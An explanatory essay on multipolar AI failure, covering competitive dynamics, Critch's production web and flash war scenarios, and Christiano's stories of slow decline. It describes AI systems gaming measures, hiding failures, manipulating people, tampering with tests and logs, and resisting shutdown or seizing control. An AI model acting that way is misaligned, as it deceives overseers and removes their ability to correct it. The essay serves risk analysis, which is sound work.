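# Multipolar failure among individually aligned AI systems, and why high pessimists rank it second

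## How AI systems that each serve their owners can produce a result nobody wants

In the study of AI risk, multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many actors and AI systems bring about together, although none of them chose it. Humanity could lose control of its future, or die out, even if every AI system does what its own user or owner wants, because competition between the owners leads to an outcome none of them would have chosen. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which people die out and no single human or machine is the cause. The better-known worry is that a single powerful AI system will turn against the wishes of its builders. Some researchers think that danger is so great and so near that they rank multipolar failure well behind it.

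The *principal* of an AI system is the person, company or government it acts for. A system is *individually aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else.

### Two firms and two faithful advisers

Suppose two firms compete in one market, and each has an individually aligned AI adviser. At both firms, people review the decisions of automated systems before those decisions take effect. Review is slow, but it catches errors. A firm that drops it can move faster and take customers from a rival that still has it. If both firms drop it, neither is faster than the other, and both have to live with the errors. Their yearly earnings, in millions, look like this:

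| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Firm A asks its adviser whether to keep review. Firm B's decision is unknown, so the adviser works through both cases. If B keeps review, A earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 6 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. A earns 2 more by dropping review in either case, so the adviser correctly recommends that. B's adviser does the same calculation and gives B the same correct advice. Both firms drop review and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping it.

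A firm that drops review gains 2 and makes its rival lose 6, whatever the rival does. Each adviser considers only its own principal's money, so it ignores the rival's loss. When both firms drop review, each gains 2 from its own choice and loses 6 from its rival's, for a net loss of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Cleverer advisers would not help, since the advice was already right. Changing one adviser does not help much either. Suppose A installs a new one that cares about the joint earnings of both firms. It recommends that A keep review, which raises joint earnings from 12 to 16 if B drops review and from 16 to 20 if B keeps it. B's adviser has no reason to change its recommendation, so B still drops review. A then earns 4 while B earns 12, so A's owners will probably want to return to their old adviser.

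A faithful adviser could, however, also point out that both firms would earn 10 under a binding agreement to keep review, and it could help write one. Any penalty above 2 for dropping review would be enough. With a penalty of 3, a firm that drops review earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps it, and 3 instead of 4 if its rival drops it too. Each adviser would now recommend keeping review, out of the same self-interest that led it to recommend dropping it before. But the firms would have to agree on what counts as review, each would need a way to check that the other still does it, and somebody would have to collect the penalty. A promise without a penalty would not change the earnings, though firms that expect to deal with each other for years may be able to rely on the threat of retaliation. Much of the later dispute is about how often AI systems would find such agreements and whether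 their principals would sign them.

Whether an adviser that never mentions the agreement is still faithful depends on how strict the test is. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, counts an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant could even build a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He calls the definition "extremely imprecise" and finds what the operator wants even harder to define than trying.

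The two firms show why the imprecision matters. Firm A wants to earn more this year, and it presumably also wants to avoid ending up at 6. An adviser that answers only the question it is asked passes a loose test of alignment but fails a stricter one, because an adviser that was really trying to serve firm A would have brought up the agreement. The stricter the test, the harder it is to describe a world full of aligned systems that still ends badly.

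The example is also far milder than a catastrophe. Earning 6 is disappointing, but the firms could bring their reviewers back next year. The table leaves out people outside the two firms, who might suffer most from unreviewed decisions. Anyone who argues that multipolar failure could lead to the loss of human control has to explain why the harm would keep growing and why nobody could reverse it.

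### Accidents, misuse and structure

Nothing in the example malfunctions and nobody in it means any harm, so it doesn't fit easily into the scheme that most analysts of AI risk used in the late 2010s. That scheme divided risks into *accidents*, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and *misuse*, in which a person uses a system unethically, such as to fake a video for political disruption. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed out this problem in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and added *structure*, meaning the incentives and relations between the actors. Their historical illustration is a contested reading of the First World War. Europe's trains worked as designed, but the railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On this reading, that helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war.

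The three perspectives suggest different ways to prevent the harm. Someone worried about misuse would try to change a malicious person's motives or limit their access to the technology. Someone worried about accidents would want more careful or more competent engineers. From a structural perspective, changing a single agent's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

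Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI and competition can affect each other. AI can change the situation in which people compete. For instance, if it helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might escalate first in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. A war could follow even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Competition can also change how people build and run AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a real example that resembles the case of the two firms.

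In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The company gave up a safety check partly because of competition, much as the firms in the example gave up review. The comparison is loose, since people made this decision without any AI adviser and much of the pressure came from inside one company.

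The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and cases like it are hard to classify as one kind of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) accepts that structural risks can overlap with accidents and misuse. It also treats one form of structural risk as essentially the same as Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend toward the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

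*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe, gives a newer division. It keeps misuse and structural risks but splits accidents into *misalignment*, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and *mistakes*, where the system does not know that harm will follow. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The two firms fit this definition well, because B still dropped review when A changed its adviser.

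Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of their safety plan. They explain that each such risk often needs its own remedy, and that this often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. They expect some of their technical work to help indirectly, since regulators can ask more of companies that know how to train a model toward a chosen target. But a company could carry out the whole plan successfully without solving the two-firm problem.

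### One person and one system, or many of each

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mainly for policymakers, while Critch and Krueger (2020) made a closely related point to AI researchers in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating to AI systems, and classify cases by the number of people and then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person instructs one system, and in multi/multi delegation, many people instruct many systems. Mixed cases include one owner with several systems and a committee in charge of one. A company or other institution can count as a single person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one, though they leave open when that is so.

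Under this scheme, each firm in the example counts as one person. Within either firm, the case is single/single delegation, and it works perfectly because the firm asks for advice that will raise its earnings and the adviser supplies it. The loss is visible only when both firms are considered together.

Critch and Krueger observed that technical research on catastrophic risk had so far dealt mostly with the single/single case, in which one AI system has to do what one person wants. They found this understandable, because that problem is already difficult in many domains, and because any human extinction caused by AI could be described as a failure to do what people wanted. But they thought an exclusive focus on that case was misleading, because they expected that solving it would lead fairly quickly to a world of many principals and many systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Once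 one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, since so much will depend on the decision. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reason to build their own.

Critch and Krueger give both an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to whether people could manage such a world by ordinary means. The optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The pessimist can point to the First World War, when commanders' tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. Critch and Krueger also imagine that ten years from now half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy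 might advance quickly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase before anyone had worked out how to contain them. They decline to predict which answer will prove right, but argue for working on the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs the results.

The ozone treaty is the more encouraging precedent, but fourteen years may be a long time by the standards of AI development.

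### Speed, number and the high pessimists

How much time people would have to notice problems and react depends on the speed of the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Critch and Krueger quote, described *superintelligence* as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and so speed up the development of better ones, which would leave people little time to react.

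The other variable is how many actors remain competitive. A *multipolar* world has several comparably powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors, and a *unipolar* world has one that dominates. Critch's stories are all multipolar. Some unfold slowly and others within a year or two, and he thinks the danger arises at either speed. Critch and Krueger also consider it conceivable that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human level.

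High pessimists are those who think extinction by misaligned AI is nearly certain on the present course. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, who set out their view in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that both men co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In October 2026 Soares put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). That estimate is for a fixed period, whereas the near certainty applies only if somebody builds superintelligence in the present way. High pessimists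 mostly rank multipolar failure second because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone before competition among aligned systems could run its course.

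## Andrew Critch's case: competitive processes that continue whichever agents take part

Andrew Critch trained as a mathematician and worked at MIRI in 2015 and 2016, then moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Around that time he concluded that researchers would neglect multipolar risks even more than unipolar ones, because multipolar risks are harder to turn into a definite problem. His earlier writing on the subject had offered no concrete extinction scenarios. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted in March 2021, described several and named what they have in common.

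Critch calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, and his everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process *robust*. The people at the front tend to choose the way, but different people may be at the front at different times, which makes it *agent-agnostic*. It may be easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go elsewhere than by persuading that person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some routes to human extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not block them and might even be harder than changing how society is organised.

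Such a process can also do good. Critch points to organisations with unusually good safety records, whose procedures keep them safe, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks. He worries about a few processes that become more dangerous as machines take over more of the steps.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with several technology companies selling a *management assistant*, a program that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and resolve some conflicts between colleagues. The assistant spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that make little use of it fall behind, which pressures the others to automate more.

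The most automated firms negotiate faster, complete more deals and begin to trade heavily with each other. They include suppliers of materials, property companies, builders, utilities and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Eventually these firms need nothing from any company outside their group, which Critch calls a *production web*. One member develops an engineering version of the assistant, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

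At this stage people are getting so many cheap goods that it is difficult to object. The firms found banks run by people too slow and now pay each other in digital currencies, so regulators trying to find out how anyone can produce so much so cheaply have no paper trail to follow. In the story, plaintiffs under competition law must show that consumers are worse off, so nobody has grounds to sue. The firms' own directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

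People eventually become certain that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then nobody can stop the firms, because their facilities are everywhere, heavily defended and necessary for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines do not, dwindle until humanity dies out.

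The story explains how people lose oversight more clearly than why the firms ruin their own shareholders. Critch writes that each firm could loosely be said to maximise production, but that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practice when the software was new. On a plain reading, those firms are running misaligned systems, and Christiano and others soon made that objection. Critch's answer depends on his view that alignment comes in degrees.

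### Different routes to the same ending

Critch rewrote the story twice to show that its details matter little. In version 1b, coding assistants come first. Engineers find that the software can run their projects, and it replaces technical staff up to the level of chief technology officer. Firms also use it to build negotiating software. A firm in the web later develops an assistant that can manage. In the first version, management was automated before engineering, but both versions lead to firms without human workers.

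In Version 1c, oversight fails again even though some banks adapt and regulators at first act as they should. These banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, and the firms go on using them. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on the firms' spending and how it benefits society. Some countries, however, relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs too or lose importance. When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

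Critch thinks that a process this robust probably contains a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Here the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A firm that keeps its human engineers has higher costs and loses customers. Whether it then replaces the engineers or shrinks, people end up doing a smaller share of the world's production. Anyone who identifies the loop can predict that this share will fall without knowing which jobs will go first or which company will sell the software.

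The three versions illustrate this idea but cannot confirm it, since Critch wrote all three endings. A reviewer who called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios still found some of its assumptions unconvincing. The reviewer observed that nearly all the stories assume a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change and always does. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel against automation. The reviewer expected that further work on the scenarios could fix most of these problems.

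This criticism probably weakens the stories' claims about speed more than their claims about direction. The loop works as long as firms that refuse to automate eventually lose ground. But a firm with loyal customers or a protected market might keep its managers for decades, and a profession that controls its own licences might never have to automate. These delays would give legislators more time to notice what is happening, and a large enough protected sector could let people keep economic power permanently. Answering the criticism would require an estimate of how quickly firms that keep people lose ground to competitors, which the stories don't include.

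### Wars and economies that move too fast for people

Some of Critch's stories leave much less room for delay. In the *flash war*, two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. In the other, people watch the system's output, with public orders to retaliate with the same force if it reports an attack. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Having people launch the weapons does not prevent the war, because both countries still rely on answering a major threat with a major threat.

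Critch acknowledges that more reliable sensors would make this war less likely and that one could call it an accident. He argues only that mutual threats were also an essential cause. He adds that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, though he can imagine one just as deadly, in which both sides reluctantly build more and more robots that hunt the other side's citizens.

The fast economic story, version 1d, starts when a company releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to create *decentralised autonomous organisations*, programs that find business deals, broker them and keep a share of the profit. There are five after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 90 many of them can predict very reliably how human institutions will behave. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information to make companies more willing to deal with them, and by day 150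 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One gives away houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and some homeowners receive cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. In the second year three of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day, and the story then ends like the others.

Critch takes no position on how fast this could happen in reality, but he thinks self-copying factories are more likely in a multipolar world than in a unipolar one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. Although the story is about failed cooperation, its three factory-building organisations avoid fighting by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Their agreement includes no terms to ensure human survival.

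### Changing the agents or changing the pressure

Critch describes the failure in the Production Web in two ways. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. In the second, pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people from control of the world and then from existence. He regards the two descriptions as compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against sidelining or killing people. The second suggests lowering competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other.

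These remedies would work differently for the two firms that had to decide whether to keep human review. One public-spirited adviser achieved little, but if both firms had installed such advisers, both would have kept review. The first remedy can therefore work, but only if it reaches every competitor, including later entrants. A newcomer with an old-fashioned adviser would earn 12 against a rival that keeps review, and would have the money to expand. A penalty for dropping review would restrain the newcomer too, whichever adviser it had, if someone could enforce the penalty.

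Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and that humanity arguably needs both. He admits that nobody yet knows how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what its companies would have to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative. He also complained that most researchers who thought technically about extinction from AI did not study such processes. He hoped that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI systems learn by interacting, would connect the two subjects.

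### Alignment as a matter of degree

In the discussion after the post, Critch explained that he uses "aligned" for a quantity that can be higher or lower, or for the process of raising it. He thought it unsafe to sort systems into aligned and misaligned, because people who do so tend to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. Raised to the power of one million, 0.9999 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while 1 is still 1.

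Critch offered this as a warning about rounding, not as a model of the economy, which would need strong assumptions. In the calculation, each of a million steps preserves 99.99% of the alignment left by the previous step. That might be roughly right for a very long chain of AI systems that pass work to each other and lose a little of the original purpose at every link. Half the alignment would be gone after about 6,900 steps. But the calculation doesn't include any correction along the way. If people recovered just 1% of the total shortfall after every step, alignment would settle at about 99%, even over a million steps.

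One can also read 0.9999 as the probability that a single system is safe. If a million systems fail independently, the chance that all of them are safe is again about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and on average 100 will be unsafe. This is a catastrophe only if 100 unsafe systems can do irreparable damage while the other systems, about 999,900 of them, work properly. Failures may not be independent. If the systems are copies of one model, they might all be safe or all be unsafe, and the chance that all are safe would stay near 0.9999.

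A lot therefore depends on whether anything corrects small errors. Critch doubted that a nearly aligned system would keep moving toward perfect alignment by itself unless it was very close to begin with. He also doubted that anyone could define "close enough" without considering the other parties the system has to bargain with.

Critch described how people might give up their means of correction. An automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want but slows the company down. The directors therefore tell it to act without them more and more often, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Each board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and alignment declines a little at each company with its directors' approval. Christiano replied that a system which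 keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want is a standard case of misalignment.

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. The automated chief executive meets a loose definition, since it follows instructions and even warns of the cost. Under a strict definition it fails at some point, though it is hard to say at which meeting or missed meeting. Whichever definition is used, Critch expects companies to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to improve their position against competitors, and he sees no reason why that should be as reliable as human survival requires.

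### His estimates in 2021

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that the leading powers had both the means and the motive to stop such a race. Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures each relax their control over AI, and the safety of its economic activity, until humanity unintentionally dies out. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single power taking over the world. He framed both figures as prices in a prediction market, where he would buy the first at 10% and sell the second at 3%, so the gap between his actual estimates could have been wider.

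He said both numbers had fallen considerably over about three years. He attributed the drop to computer scientists being more willing to discuss bad outcomes and to governments pushing to regulate the industry.

Critch also sketched how the race might start. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a subculture within A comes to prefer efficient business to those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B negotiate. A grows more productive and begins to threaten B's position. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, and B responds by letting a similar one develop. The AI systems faithfully serve the members of the subcultures, who at some point lose control as well. The sketch assumes that people who care only about power grow richer than people who care about other things but also invest for the future. Critch's reason was that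 the second group will often find it easiest to invest in the first or copy it.

### Accountability and a less certain ending

Two years later, Critch developed the idea more formally with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm a whole society by who would be accountable. If a unified group such as a company or an army created the technology, its impact may be bigger or worse than the group expected, the group may foresee the harm and tolerate it, or criminals or states may use the technology as a weapon. If no such group exists, Critch and Russell call the type of harm *diffusion of responsibility*. Their real-world example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which trading programs from many companies together caused and which people were able to reverse.

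The Production Web appears under this heading with some changes. Its firms now pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly explains why the firms would keep expanding, since human leaders often want their companies to grow. Quality of life improves in almost every country at first. The ending is also less certain than in 2021. As vital resources run down, people must decide together when and how to physically shut the web down. In the best case, they succeed but endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the automated companies or die before they can organise a defence.

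Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping the people who use it.
2. Institutions hand over control gradually, because they need to work faster and because other automated institutions make the quickest trading partners.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow down.
4. Once the automated firms can supply each other with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

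Steps 1 and 2 extend existing trends. Step 3 is a prediction about politics, and step 4 requires an economy that can run entirely without people as workers or customers. To show that an industry can escape the control of the society that built it, Critch and Russell point to fossil fuels and tobacco, where companies obstructed regulation for years. The comparison supports step 3 better than step 4, because those companies still depended on human customers.

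The remedies mainly address the pressure and the lack of oversight. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they now report their use of money. They also want at least one institution to watch how automated systems interact worldwide, since individual companies may be unable to notice the harm. The institution would regularly judge whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. They expect this to require a new technical discipline that draws on control theory, economics, law and political theory.

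### Industrial dehumanisation

By October 2024 Critch had become far more pessimistic. Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work people can do, before the end of 2029 with 80% probability. He then divided the 85% between two routes:

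| Route to extinction | Total probability | Main period in which it becomes unavoidable | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 points before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| People gradually cede control after AGI arrives | 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

On these figures, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding the first route, but if it does, it still has about a 77% chance of dying out by the second. Critch calls the second route *industrial dehumanisation*. A podcast interview the following month, Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), also presented this slower process as his most likely scenario.

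The comparison with 2021 is rough, because losing control of an early AGI system is not quite the same event as a unipolar takeover. Still, Critch's estimate for the slow route rose from at least 10% to 50%, and his estimate for the nearest equivalent of a takeover rose from at most 3% to 35%. The second rose by a larger factor, so the two risks are now closer in relative size. His overall level of alarm is now not very far from that of the high pessimists, but he assigns the larger share of the risk to what happens after people have kept control of the first systems.

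He also changed his explanation. Nobody wants the outcome in the 2021 stories, but in 2024 he expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate machines replacing humanity, and to gain power as this happened, until they died too. He called this attitude *successionism*. His impression, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, was that more than 1% of AI developers held it, and perhaps as many as 10%. If he is right, better alignment would not remove the danger, because an AI system could faithfully obey an owner who does not mind if humanity ends. The 2024 explanation is also a less clear case of multipolar failure, since some of the participants accept the catastrophe in advance.

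Critch responded by working on AI for healthcare. Companies in healthcare, farming, education and entertainment have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, because their customers are people, not machines. If these industries profit enough from AI over the next few years, he argues, they can lobby for laws that protect people as a special interest group. The plan relies on the kind of friction that the reviewer of his 2021 post had criticized him for leaving out. Industries with political influence would shield themselves and their customers from competition that would otherwise eliminate both.

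A commenter on the healthtech post could not see how the slow route would be what killed people. The commenter thought that technology powerful enough for AI to escape human control would also make attack much easier than defence. Even if people solved the control problem, somebody would probably use that technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone quickly, long before farms and factories stopped serving them. Critch's dates allow about ten years between the arrival of AGI and the point of no return, but if the commenter is right, a world with such weapons might not last that long. The commenter also asked how anyone could keep human-serving industries going in practice.

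Critch returned to the subject with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper classifies events that kill all or almost all people by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. An event counts as intentional even if the intention was to kill only some people. In the paper's story about states, leaders show toughness by programming "red lines" into fleets of drones, and each automatic counterattack crosses another line until the fighting is global. The story resembles the flash war, but the taxonomy counts it as intentional killing by states, even though no government wanted everyone dead.

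Their unintentional story is a new version of the Production Web. Robots become common, people befriend them, and a growing number of countries grant some of them legal rights. In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for their creators and supporters. They soon outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land, and most of the remaining people starve. The puzzle about the shareholders in the 2021 story no longer arises, because most of the robots have no owners to betray. But the story is also less about individually aligned AI, since a robot that works for itself has no principal.

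## Paul Christiano's story of slow decline through measurable goals

In Critch's main story, competition gradually pushes people out of the economy. Paul Christiano had described a similar decline two years earlier. In his version, the cause is that people train AI systems to improve whatever they can measure, and the measures slowly diverge from what people want. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers.

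Christiano published the account in March 2019 as *What failure looks like*. He thought that real failure would probably look different from the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Part I of the essay describes a slow decline in which humanity goes "out with a whimper", and in Part II it goes out with a bang. He considered these the most important problems if people fail at *intent alignment*, his term for alignment as he had defined it in 2018, which depends on a system's motives.

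### Preventing crime and preventing reports of crime

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, and somebody has to understand the question. Christiano lists several such pairs of easy and hard goals, including raising people's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies as long as their results can be scored.

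Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with actually preventing crime. Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and residents report half of them. The police train an AI system to reduce the 5,000 reports. Extra patrols would prevent a tenth of the crimes and leave 4,500 reports. A longer, more confusing complaint form would prevent no crimes, but if it cut the share that residents report to 40%, only 4,000 reports would remain, so the system would recommend the form.

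At this stage the mistake is easy to correct. Victims complain to their neighbours and to journalists, and the city starts an annual survey asking residents whether they have been robbed or attacked. If the city trains the system on the survey instead, the form no longer improves the system's score and the patrols become its best option, so crime falls. In Christiano's story, too, people overcome such problems for a while by noticing them, improving the measures and banning particular abuses.

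A more capable system has more ways to improve the survey results. It could learn which announcements make residents feel safe, or which victims it can persuade that nothing criminal happened. Christiano expects automated law enforcement to eventually create a false sense of security, hide its own failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens.

Officials would now have to judge thousands of tactics they barely understand, so they would bring in a second AI system to audit the first. But they would have to train the auditor on something measurable too, perhaps how rarely anyone overturns its findings, and an auditor can do well on that by writing findings nobody can check. Christiano thinks that in the end, millions of systems with simple goals like this would together work against any large attempt at reform.

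Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would sense it vaguely, and populist movements would demand change without knowing what to change. A state that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether the situation was bad, since most people would be getting richer for a time and the machines' influence would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. By the time civilisation spread to other stars, present human values would be one force among many, and a fairly weak one. Part I alone therefore describes humans losing control, but it doesn't require anyone to die.

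The early stages need no new assumptions, because human institutions already find ways to look better than they are. The later stages depend on AI making it easier to game a measure than to check it. Christiano expects this because gaming a measure takes only trial and error, while checking it takes understanding. But he doesn't estimate how large the difference would be, and AI could also make detectives and journalists much better at finding things out. A city that gained enough from this improvement could keep repairing its measures for decades.

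### The sudden breakdown in Part II

In Part II, some systems seek influence for themselves. Training tries many *policies*, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation would also score well, because scoring well is how a system gains influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right goal before it was capable enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

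The police system in Part I optimizes for a good survey result, and it would stop deceiving residents if deception no longer improved that result. An influence-seeking system improves the result only as long as doing so keeps it in charge. Officials might see no difference between the two for years. In one of the failures Christiano imagines, somebody discovers the bad behaviour, the city tries to switch off the influence-seeking system, and it seizes resources and defends itself.

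A single failure like that would probably be survivable. The catastrophe comes once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, and the disruption pushes others into conditions unlike those they trained in. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because they now give more weight to who holds power afterwards. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

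The slow decline creates the conditions for this. It leaves the police, the army and the civil service dependent on automated systems whose behavior people cannot reliably measure. If people then give more responsibility to whichever systems seem well behaved, they reward skill at seeming well behaved. Promptly fixing every small failure can also backfire, because people may then never see a medium-sized failure that would frighten them into acting.

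In an undated talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described how a system trained on results might go from petty cheating to something much worse. It could flatter the people who rate it, write code that interferes with their tests, falsify logs, or compromise a server so that nobody can reconstruct what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems jointly disempower humanity so that nobody can ever lower their scores. When people catch a system cheating and penalise it, the system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only when nobody will find out. Christiano thought it unclear which lesson training would teach. Either would reduce the number of detected cheats, so a fall in that number would be weak evidence of safety. He did not expect systems to progress steadily from minor to extreme cheating, because a half-measure that people detect earns a bad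 score and a clever system would skip it. He expected that if the problem was real, experiments would probably reveal it clearly in advance.

### Better sensors and the same result

The people in Christiano's second story are much more competent than those in his first. He posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, after Critch's post reminded him that he had written it. He deliberately made society more competent than he expected, alignment somewhat harder and the outcome worse. *Outer* alignment concerns whether people train a system on the right goal. In this story, the systems faithfully learn the goal they are trained on and keep trying to make events look good to people.

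AI systems build factories, invest money and design weapons, and they soon move too fast for anyone to judge their plans, so people judge the results instead. Some early results are embarrassing. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while faking the messages coming out of the city.

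These problems are easy to fix. People penalise a system whenever a fraud comes to light later, recalculate its score from corrected accounts, and watch the city by satellite as well. The systems learn to treat this quarter's figures only as evidence of what people will conclude next year. People audit the auditors and install so many cameras that anyone who tampers with one shows up on a hundred others. When drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules and surveillance make attacks traceable, and cities become safe again. Everyone can tell that nobody is dying, though hardly anyone understands how the rules work.

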